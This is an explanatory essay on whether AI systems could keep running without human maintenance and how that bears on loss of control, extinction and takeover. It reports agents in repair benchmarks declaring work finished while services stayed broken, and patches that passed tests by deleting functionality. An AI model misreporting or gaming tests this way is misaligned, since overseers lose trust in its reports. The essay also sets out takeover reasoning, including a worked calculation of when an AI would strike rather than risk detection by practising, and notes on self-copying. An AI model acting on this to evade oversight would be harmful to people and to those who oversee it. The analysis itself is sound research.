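# Whether AI systems could maintain themselves without people, and what that means for loss of control

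## What has to be maintained for an AI system to keep running?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Computers load the weights onto specialised chips and use them to work out a response to each request. The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own cooling and backup power. People keep all of this working, along with the electricity grids that power the data centres and the long chain of mines, factories and repair firms that supplies both.

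That dependence has become part of the debate over whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. Some writers argue that an AI that got rid of people would soon break down, because nobody would be left to replace a burnt-out power supply or run a chip factory. Others answer that robots will eventually do this work, or that an AI could take power while people keep doing the repairs. Which view is right depends partly on what breaks, how fast, and how much of the repair work needs people.

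### Loss of control and takeover

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as a scenario where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous year's edition used a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording. The difference matters for maintenance because a government might be able to stop a rogue system only by switching off the national grid. The 2026 definition would count that as loss of control because of the extreme cost, while the earlier one would not, because the government would still have a clear path to regaining control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*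 (2026) bases its incident-response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

Other definitions of loss of control are broader. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) cite the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a single model. They also point out that some researchers mean a sudden breakout from a laboratory, while others mean a gradual process in which society comes to depend on AI and people stop overseeing it.

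Takeover is a narrower idea than loss of control. It means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity, whether or not people survive. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. Takeover can also happen without extinction, as Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). An AI that killed everyone would then have to maintain its own machines, while one that ruled over living people could leave that work to them.

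### The layers under a running model

The top layer is software. An inference engine, which loads the model's weights and passes requests through them, runs on top of operating systems and network code, and the product that users see runs on top of the engine. Most faults are mundane. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 production incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, mostly because requests timed out or the machines ran out of resources. Automatic checks caught 115 of the 156 before a customer reported them. AI tools helped sort the alerts, but most fixes still needed a human decision.

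Faults that don't cause crashes are harder to catch. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a count of 929 bugs across five inference engines, more than 35% of which showed up as symptoms other than crashes, such as wrong outputs or hangs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has had such faults more than once, though the model's weights were fine each time. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. In March and April 2026, three separate changes degraded its coding tool, Claude Code. In one of them, engineers deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning because the interface seemed to freeze while the model thought. Users complained for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and Anthropic's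 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

Users reported the problem in both episodes. No sensor detects that a model's answers are slightly worse than they were last month, so an AI running itself would have to keep testing its output against old results, and the degraded model might be the one evaluating those tests.

Below the software are the servers and the cables between them. Monitoring software usually spots a dead chip, power supply or network switch within minutes because it stops responding. A technician then replaces the part. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) note in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a yearly review from the data-centre research body Uptime Institute, that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart their runs to deal with failed components. Network outages most often come from botched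 configuration changes, which an engineer (or an AI) can undo from a keyboard. Repairing a cut cable, however, means sending a crew to the break. Damage to outside fibre lines, through accident, theft, sabotage or the environment, was the leading cause of the publicly reported outages that Uptime collected in 2025.

Operators replace their servers about every 41 months, according to Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*. They mostly replace servers that still work, so a server can last longer than this. The interval was about 44 months in 2023, when Intel had few new processors worth the upgrade, and it has shortened since then largely because newer machines do more work.

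Cooling and backup power also have to be maintained. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so pumps, fans and chillers have to run whenever the chips do. If the mains supply drops, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) power the site for a few minutes while a transfer switch moves it over to diesel generators. Faults in this equipment cause many outages. In Uptime's 2025 survey, power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent impactful outages, though only 96 operators answered that question. Operators most often blame UPS units, followed by transfer switches and generators.

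Sensors detect most of these faults immediately, but electricians and mechanics have to repair them. More than half of the operators in the 2026 survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates for these jobs. Operators are also wary of giving AI even the non-physical parts of the work. Donnellan and colleagues found that 71% would let a properly trained system analyse sensor data and rank alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

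People also cause many of the faults they later repair. In the outage analysis, 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least a little to their outages, most commonly because staff had not followed procedure. An unattended data centre would have fewer of these mistakes, but nobody would change its filters, so today's outage counts are an unreliable guide to how it would fare.

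Data centres depend on the electricity grid. A well-built site can keep running through a blackout on its own generators, so Uptime does not expect grid failure to be a primary cause of outages. But the switchover sometimes fails, and the generators run only as long as diesel keeps arriving, which a long blackout can prevent. An AI would detect the loss of mains power immediately, but it could not repair a fallen power line from inside a server. Utility crews and power-station staff do that kind of work. Data centres now also add to the strain on the grid, and Donnellan and colleagues mention near misses that could have become major grid outages.

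The industries that make chips and spare parts are at the bottom. Problems there are easy to overlook because they take time to reach a data centre. If a transformer factory closes, the data centre keeps running, and its operator finds out only when a transformer fails and no replacement comes. This is already happening in a mild form. Demand for generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems has exceeded the world's supply, and some operators have bought second-hand equipment or turned to suppliers with no track record in data centres. Uptime believes these substitutes contributed to several failures.

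When a supply chain breaks, everyone who works in it helps fix it, including miners, chemists, machinists, lorry drivers and the engineers who tune a chip factory's machines. In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Farms, for example, have more machinery than ever, but their combine harvesters would sit idle without farmers.

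### How fast equipment runs down

How well a stock of equipment holds up depends on its failure rate and its repair time. The failure rate, written λ, is the share of a type of component that breaks in a year. The repair time is how long a broken component stays out of service before someone fixes or replaces it. As long as repairs continue, the share out of action stays at roughly the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. Measured failure rates differ between chips and operators, but suppose that 5% of chips fail each year and a replacement takes two weeks. Out of 100,000 chips, about 190 would then be down on any given day.

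Without replacements the losses pile up. If the same share of the surviving chips fails each year, the fraction still working after t years is

e^(-λt)

At the illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, λ is 0.05, and about 5,000 of 100,000 chips fail in the first year. After five years, e^(-0.25) of the chips, or about 78%, still work. Half have failed after roughly 14 years.

This is slower than many people would guess, but the formula overstates how long the equipment would last. It assumes a constant failure rate, whereas ageing machines tend to fail more often. It also follows one component at a time, although a chip needs other components to run. If each chip depends on a power supply that fails at 5% a year and a pump that fails at 10%, with no spares for either, adding the chip's own 5% gives a total rate of 20%, and only about 37% of the chips are still running after five years. The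 formula also leaves out shared failures. If the grid and the generators are both down, every working chip in the building stops.

### Four degrees of independence

An AI could "maintain itself" in several senses, and people who argue about this often switch between them. Most of these senses fall under four degrees of independence.

| Degree | What the AI does | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
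| Software repair | Finds and fixes faults in its own code and settings | People for all physical work, and for the knowledge of how to do it |
| Directed human labour | Works out each physical repair and tells people how to carry it out | Human hands, willing or coerced |
| Salvage | Survives without people, using robots to keep existing chips, solar panels and machines going | A stock of equipment that nobody is renewing |
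| Self-sufficiency | Makes replacements for everything, including the machines that make the replacements | Raw materials and energy |

Directed human labour is the least familiar of these. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, describes a scenario in which workers wear earpieces and head-mounted cameras and follow an AI's instructions step by step. The workers need no training in chip-making because the AI supplies the expertise. They provide the dexterity and are physically present wherever things break.

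In the salvage case, no people are involved and the surviving-fraction formula applies. An AI could slow the decline by moving good parts out of broken machines or by running fewer chips at a time, but it could not reverse the decline.

Cotra gave the clearest definition of self-sufficiency in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. She says this would require robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mines for high-purity quartz, plants to turn the quartz into silicon wafers, lithography machines to etch the wafers into chips, and new data centres and power sources to run the chips.

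The definition requires growth, so a population that only replaced its losses would not meet it. It also depends on what people have built. If AIs were capable of running every power station but humans still did the work by hand, the AIs might not have the robots they needed when the humans vanished. Cotra accepts this because she expects companies to automate the chip and power industries about as soon as they can. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, which Lee disputes. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs around the system and nobody knows whether it could keep running without them.

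Cotra links self-sufficiency specifically to extinction, because an AI that wiped out humanity before it could maintain itself would also destroy itself. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while people still did key physical tasks for them, so she does not treat self-sufficiency as the point where danger starts.

A model's ability to copy itself is separate from its ability to run without people, though the two are easy to confuse. A model that copies its weights to a computer in another building can survive a fire in the first building, or an operator's attempt to switch it off there. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet copy themselves reliably in the real world. The models had trouble with steps such as the identity checks for renting cloud computers, although in at least one laboratory study a model copied what researchers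 had presented as its own weights to a new server. Some of the evidence came from models that were already old, such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may well do better.

Even an AI that could copy itself perfectly would still depend on working hardware. Each computer running a copy needs fans, electricity and a technician. Copying doesn't add to the world's supply of chips or make them fail less often. An AI could fit more copies on the same hardware by distilling itself into smaller models or making its code more efficient, and Cotra expects it would do this first. She also expects those savings to run out, after which every further copy would need more chips, buildings and power.

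## Why would needing human maintenance make AI less dangerous?

An AI that relies on people to repair its hardware has a reason to keep them alive. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made a similar argument about machines in a half-joking letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. The letter appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) under the title "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler expected machines to overtake people and then treat them well, because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would have to feed the machines, repair them and build new ones, so the machines would be in serious trouble if humanity died out.

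Butler still thought people had reason to fear machines that depended on them. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he was certain that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He also saw that the dependence might end. Machines that could reproduce without help seemed remote to him, but he noted that people had every reason to want them. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could no longer do this, their servitude had already begun.

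### The argument in steps

The modern version of the argument answers people who think AI could kill everyone. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for example, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. One common reason for this worry is that an AI with ambitious goals might get rid of people because they are in its way. The dependence argument replies that this would backfire:

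1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. It can achieve them only if it keeps running.
3. It can keep running only if people maintain its hardware, its power supply and the industries behind them.
4. So killing or disabling those people would defeat the AI's goals.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only concerns the AI's interests. To conclude that the AI won't do it, we must also assume that the AI understands its dependence and acts on that understanding. People who make the argument seldom mention this assumption.

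A cruder version makes no assumptions about goals, and holds that if an AI attacked humanity, its hardware would fail before it had killed everyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, attributes this view to a single speaker. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so even a very powerful AI would still need human infrastructure. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would fail too, and some people would survive. That may be true, but most people could still die.

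### Heninger's dilemma

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at the same moment. Jeffrey Heninger answered him in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

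Heninger points out that both sides would lose such a conflict. Power stations need staff, and parts of the grid keep breaking. He estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years. The AI would then need new ones, which come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few firms, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have never written down and pass on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have found it hard to copy.

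Heninger accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to maintain itself without people, but he asks how it could be confident of success without trying. A plan for making chips can look right and still fail in the factory, and an AI that had already killed everyone could not get human help to fix it. Better robots would reduce the AI's risk of failure but not remove it, since most people find skilled trades hard to learn even though they have good hands.

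The AI could practise maintaining itself first, but Heninger thinks people could detect a superintelligent AI making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid far more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its intentions. Practising may therefore alert the people who could stop it, but if it strikes without practising, its survival depends on untested skills. He also warns against asking an AI to do something that would test these skills, such as designing a space probe that can build copies of itself.

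A rough calculation makes the dilemma clearer. Let p be the AI's chance of keeping itself going if it kills everyone now, q its chance if it completes its tests first, and d the chance that people notice the tests and stop it. Striking now is the better bet when

p > (1 − d)q

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success (p) if it strikes without testing, and a 90% chance (q) if it tests first and isn't caught. If people would catch it half the time, testing first gives it a 45% chance overall, so it does better to test first. But if they would catch it nine times out of ten, testing first gives it only a 9% chance, and striking without testing looks better. Watching for tests is therefore not enough to deter an AI. The AI also needs an option it prefers to both gambles, such as achieving some of its goals while people stay in charge. An AI that expected its developer to delete it next month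 wouldn't have that option.

Heninger also considers whether the AI could force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it had learnt their jobs. He argues that it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which is harder to achieve than getting a small group in one place to cooperate. This argument isn't very convincing, because most people in a supply chain already take orders from somebody they have never met. An AI could recruit many of them by paying ordinary wages.

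Heninger is more careful about the possibility that the AI wouldn't care whether it survived. The scenario he is criticising assumes that the AI has long-term goals, and staying alive helps with almost any of those. If it had none, his argument wouldn't apply, but the AI would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. He says an AI that acted like people who kill others and then themselves would still be a problem.

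One commenter on the essay agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complained that Heninger hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view and so had overlooked "obvious partial mitigations". The criticism is fair, because Heninger asks whether an AI could recreate its entire supply chain, when it might get by for a while with much less. It could stockpile spare parts, run on older and simpler chips, or keep some of the engineers alive. These measures wouldn't make it independent, but each would give it more time to learn.

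Another problem with relying on people to notice the tests is that companies may run the tests themselves. If a chip manufacturer pays for an AI that can operate its factory, everyone will see the AI learning to do it, but few will be alarmed. Companies have much the same incentive to automate that Butler noticed in 1863. People would benefit from Heninger's dilemma only if they recognised that a series of profitable projects had also taught an AI to maintain itself without them.

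### RAND's three scenarios

Heninger's essay is about whether an AI would have reason to kill everyone. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war, looked only at whether an AI could do it. Its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

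Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

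Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But he also thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. RAND's team couldn't say whether extinction this way was likely, but did not rule it out.

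Human maintenance matters most if an AI is trying to wipe out humanity. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team expects the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI would lose the staff who run its power stations while it was still hunting for survivors. The team's report therefore lists four capabilities that an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to connect with key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers". Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail.

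An AI that depended on human maintenance would probably lose the workers it needed long before humanity died out. If a disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, chip factories with 5,000 workers each would have, on average, one survivor for every two factories.

RAND's report calls deliberately heating the planet a true extinction threat, though the team wasn't sure how AI would be instrumental in it. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth too hot for humans.

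For this scenario, The Sociable reports only three minimum requirements: large-scale chemical manufacturing, secrecy and the objective of causing extinction. The list leaves out surviving without human maintainers. The AI would need people to make the gases, but once released, the gases would keep heating the planet even after the last server failed. Vermeer's claim that an AI would need all four capabilities therefore looks too strong.

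An AI's breakdown also might not save the species. The report notes that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the survivors could outlast the AI that attacked them and still die out later as a result of the attack.

### Control without killing everyone

In a published reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. Its main complaint was that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and led the country to surrender. Once an AI was in control, the organisation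 argued, it could cause extinction later by any method and at any speed.

The Rotterdam example makes this sound a bit too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI without soldiers or robots would need people to do the army's job. The Observatory answers that an AI could hire or manipulate them. RAND could also reply that it set out to study extinction, not takeover.

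A more damaging objection to the dependence argument is that needing electricians gives an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not a reason to let them choose their government. The AI might even have a reason to take power over them, because workers who are free to refuse could shut it down. Needing people can therefore make extinction less likely while making takeover more attractive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats literal extinction and permanent human disempowerment as different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several things that AI would have to do much better before it could cause humanity to lose control. These include planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, but not repairing its own hardware.

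An AI would not necessarily need a body to be dangerous. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason. His comparison shows why lacking a body is weak evidence of safety, since people on Earth would still be running the power stations during the attack. It doesn't show that either group would win.

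If an AI did take over in this way, it could not safely kill off its human workforce until it had a replacement. How reassuring this is depends on how long the replacement would take. Butler's horses are a discouraging precedent, because people looked after horses while they needed them for transport and farm work, but kept far fewer once lorries and tractors could do the same jobs.

### Where the premises fail

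The dependence argument applies best to one specific threat, an AI that plans ahead and is considering whether to kill everyone before it can maintain itself. Such an AI would have a strong reason to wait, because it would still need people to keep it running. In other dangerous situations, one or more of the argument's premises are false.

The premise that the AI has long-term goals is a guess about future systems, and Heninger isn't sure it is right. An AI that only wanted to finish a task this week would lose nothing by damaging a chip industry it would need in five years. It probably wouldn't try to conquer the world, but it could do a lot of harm while working on its task. For example, it might get more processing power by taking over computers that a power company needed.

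Even an AI with long-term goals might not have to keep running to achieve them. Some goals need no further work once they are achieved, so an AI that wanted to destroy something, or to make some future event impossible, could succeed and then break down. An AI might also expect a different AI to carry on its work. Goals that can be achieved once and for all may be less common than ones that need continual effort, but nobody has a reliable way of predicting which goals an advanced AI would have.

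The premise that AI needs human work is the best supported of the three, at least for now. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader suggested in response that such robots be banned, partly to ensure that computers still need people. Without a rule of that kind, the premise will eventually stop being true. An AI population that was self-sufficient in the sense that Cotra and Lee debate could kill everyone without harming itself, so the argument would give it no reason not to.

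An AI's need for human maintenance might also protect fewer people than it seems to. The AI would need a workforce, and that workforce would need farmers, doctors and teachers, but all of them together might be a small part of the world's population. Nobody has worked out how many people a stripped-down chip and power industry would require. If 50 million were enough, an AI could kill more than 99% of humanity and still have the workers it needs.

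The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the AI understands its dependence on people and acts on it. Vermeer says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a catastrophe that left many people alive could. An AI might overestimate its own repair skills. A less capable system might cripple a country's electricity grid without considering who would fix the equipment it was running on. It would destroy itself in the process, but people would still have lost their power and water.

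RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a similar disaster in an exercise where participants advised the US president during a major cyberattack. After a week of game time, they learnt that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and armed forces. The agents' motives were unknown in the scenario. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

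The exercise's designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread, so it isn't a forecast, but it is a useful example of a crisis in which the dependence argument would help little. The president's advisers couldn't count on the agents' self-interest without knowing what the agents wanted. Repair crews might also keep the agents running without meaning to, because hospitals and banks would need many of the same computers.

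The argument doesn't apply to people who use AI as a weapon. If a terrorist group asked a model to help design a pathogen, the group would decide whether to release it, and the model's need for electricity and spare parts wouldn't affect that decision. *Why They Disagree* includes a comparable argument about human attackers, again from a single speaker, who says that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because they would have trouble protecting themselves and because international agreements ban them. The difficulty of protecting themselves may well deter most governments, but it is less likely to deter attackers who are willing to die.

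## How well can AI systems repair software?

Software would be the easiest part of a running model's infrastructure for an AI to maintain without people, because the work isn't physical. AI systems already do a good deal of this work. They are better at writing a fix than at making sure it has worked, and some of the best-known tests of their skill have turned out to be faulty.

### The repair loop

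Suppose an online shop stops loading for some of its customers. Whoever repairs it, a person or a machine, goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Detect the fault.** Monitoring software raises an alarm because one request in five is timing out.
2. **Locate it.** The logs show that the shop's programs are queueing for the database. An update an hour ago cut the number of connections the database accepts from 200 to 20.
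3. **Propose a change.** The repairer decides to put the limit back to 200.
4. **Test it.** The repairer tries the new limit on a copy of the system and checks that nothing else breaks.
5. **Deploy it.** The new limit goes into the live shop, and the repairer watches whether the timeouts stop.
6. **Undo it if it fails.** If the shop gets worse, the repairer restores the previous settings and starts again.

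Here, undoing the original update would also have fixed the shop. Engineers call this a rollback and often try it first, since it can bring a service back before anyone understands the fault. But a rollback restores only the program and its settings. If the fault charged 300 customers twice, someone still has to find the duplicate payments and refund them.

In 2001, IBM began promoting the idea of machines that run this loop themselves. It called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that controls the heartbeat without conscious thought. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed giving each part of a computer system a manager program that would monitor the part, analyse the readings, plan a response and carry it out.

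In one example from Kephart and Chess, an accounting system installs five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, so the system returns to its old version and uses its logs to identify the faulty module. It then sends a report to a human programmer, who fixes the module. Their proposed design automated nearly every step of a repair except writing a new fix. A self-healing system could install an existing patch, but if there was none, a person had to write one.

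### GenProg and its re-analysis

GenProg, a program from the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico, tried to write the fixes too. It needed a faulty program, tests that the program passed, and at least one test that it failed because of the bug. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes how GenProg searched for a repair.

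GenProg gave each statement in the program a weight. A statement that ran only during the failing test got 1.0, one that also ran during passing tests got 0.1, and one that no test reached got zero. GenProg then made random edits, mostly to statements with high weights. An edit could delete a statement, replace it with one copied from elsewhere in the program, or insert a copied statement. GenProg kept the versions that passed the most tests, combined and altered them, and repeated this until one passed every test.

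In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. The average repair took 96 minutes on rented computers and cost $7.32.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 bugs that GenProg had supposedly fixed, the patched programs gave wrong output even on the inputs in the tests. Some test scripts didn't check the output, only whether the program ended with an exit code of 0, which normally means that it finished without reporting an error.

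Other patches did pass proper tests, but 104 of these 110 amounted to deleting some of what the program did, so that it no longer attempted the task it had been failing. Some of these deletions removed useful features, and some opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues built a program called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed 3 of the bugs, one more than GenProg. When they gave GenProg better tests and reran it on the bugs it had got wrong, it produced no patches.

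The benchmark partly explains the low score, since 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes by developers and needed no fix. Even so, fixing only 2 of the remaining 69 is a poor result.

### A patch that passes its tests and is still wrong

Any repairer that judges its work by tests can make GenProg's mistake. Suppose a data centre sets its fans according to the average of its temperature sensors. A program adds up the readings and divides by the number of sensors that responded. One night a network fault cuts off every sensor, so the program divides by zero and crashes. It has two tests:

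| Input | The test passes if |
|---|---|
| Readings of 20°C and 30°C | The program returns 25°C |
| No readings | The program doesn't crash |

The program fails the second test, so an AI adds one line before the division:

```
if count == 0: return 0
```

Both tests now pass. But the next time the sensors drop out, the program will return an average of 0°C, so the fans will slow down and the servers will overheat. The crash was safer because it would have set off an alarm. A correct patch would run the fans at full speed and alert somebody. A third test that requires full fan speed when there are no readings would catch the bad patch, but only if someone thinks to write it.

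Kephart and Chess expected that it would be virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complicated as the real one, and suggested running new components alongside trusted ones that did a similar job. This helps when a trusted component exists, but it is less useful for a fault that nobody has seen before.

### Security flaws

Language models have greatly improved automatic repair since GenProg, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed. This competition, run by the US defence department's research agency, DARPA, gave teams two years to build systems that could find and patch security flaws in open-source software. Seven teams reached the final. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, reports that the final involved about 143 hours of fully autonomous operation.

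In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. The competing AI systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and the teams spent about $152 per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws.

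These totals combine all seven systems, so they don't show how well any one system did. DARPA describes the patch rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of the 63 planted and about 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the teams provided 11 patches for such flaws. The finalists then searched other open-source software for further prize money. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time that search ended in March 2026.

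Security flaws are unusually well suited to automatic repair. A system can often prove that a flaw exists by finding an input that crashes the program, then use the same input to test the patch. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said there was evidence that finding a flaw helped the systems to patch it. A bug that makes a shop's software charge some customers twice provides no such test, because the program doesn't crash.

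The competition also didn't require the systems to install their patches on working computers, such as a hospital's, or deal with any problems that followed. The systems only had to submit the patches for scoring.

### Repairing services while they run

Other researchers have tested the end of the loop by giving AI agents a faulty live service. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Two 2025 benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, worked this way, and several more followed in 2026. These benchmarks differ most in what counts as a repair.

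| Benchmark | What the agent has to repair | When a repair counts |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Faults in demonstration applications (48 tasks, some only diagnosis) | Every service is up afterwards |
| ITBench | 42 scenarios of failing services | The alert clears |
| SREGym | 90 problems, with background noise | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks, mostly in realistic business applications | The service stays healthy under traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent has damaged nothing else |
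| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults in a 90-minute run | The agent fixes the fault before the benchmark removes it |

An agent can satisfy the easier definitions of repair without fixing the underlying fault. If restarting a program clears an alert for ten minutes, ITBench's rule may count the fault as repaired, even if the program is slowly running out of memory and will fail again hours later.

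On the SREGym benchmark (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), the best agents repaired up to 78.5% of problems and correctly diagnosed up to 72.6%. The repair rate may have been higher because a restart or a rollback can work without anyone knowing the cause. Agents' results also differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure, so an average score is a poor guide to how an agent would handle the next failure.

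*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is harder to pass by luck. It gave agents an hour for each task and ran 3,000 trials with current models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring about 64% at its best setting. Averaged over all its settings, it scored 59%, compared with 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With only 20 tasks and three attempts at each setting, that gap could be due to chance.

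The agents found the problem quickly, taking their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared the job finished while the service was still unhealthy, for instance because it was still working through a backlog of requests or the fault had left inconsistent records. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. For example, some agents corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

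Giving the models more time to reason helped only a little. Among the models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a run more than doubled. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly need to check their repairs under real traffic and then leave them alone. It looks like training could teach agents to do this, so the 64% figure may soon be out of date.

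People still seem to be well ahead of automated methods in at least one kind of repair. In DBA-Bench, a test on live databases cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

Agents did far worse when new faults kept arriving. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put each agent in charge of a service for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrived, typically with around six active at once. Nobody told the agent when a fault had started. The benchmark woke it every two minutes, and it had to work out what was wrong from a stream of alerts.

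The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and locating faults. The method that repaired the most faults while they were active was a set of fixed rules with no language model, and it repaired 2.4% of them. As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more incident reports but took few extra actions. One method left users with about 50% more disruption than if it had done nothing.

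These results make agents look worse than they are. Tian and colleagues used two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and a human team might also struggle to diagnose and repair six overlapping faults in that time. One agent correctly rolled back a faulty update two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect. When a run had only five faults, one agent that had handled none in the main runs took 16.7% of the faults from alert to repair. That rate is still low, but the improvement suggests that much of the difficulty comes from doing several repairs at once.

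### What the coding benchmarks measured

Companies usually quote much higher scores than these for software repair. Those scores come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers check the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the top score on that set was 80.9%.

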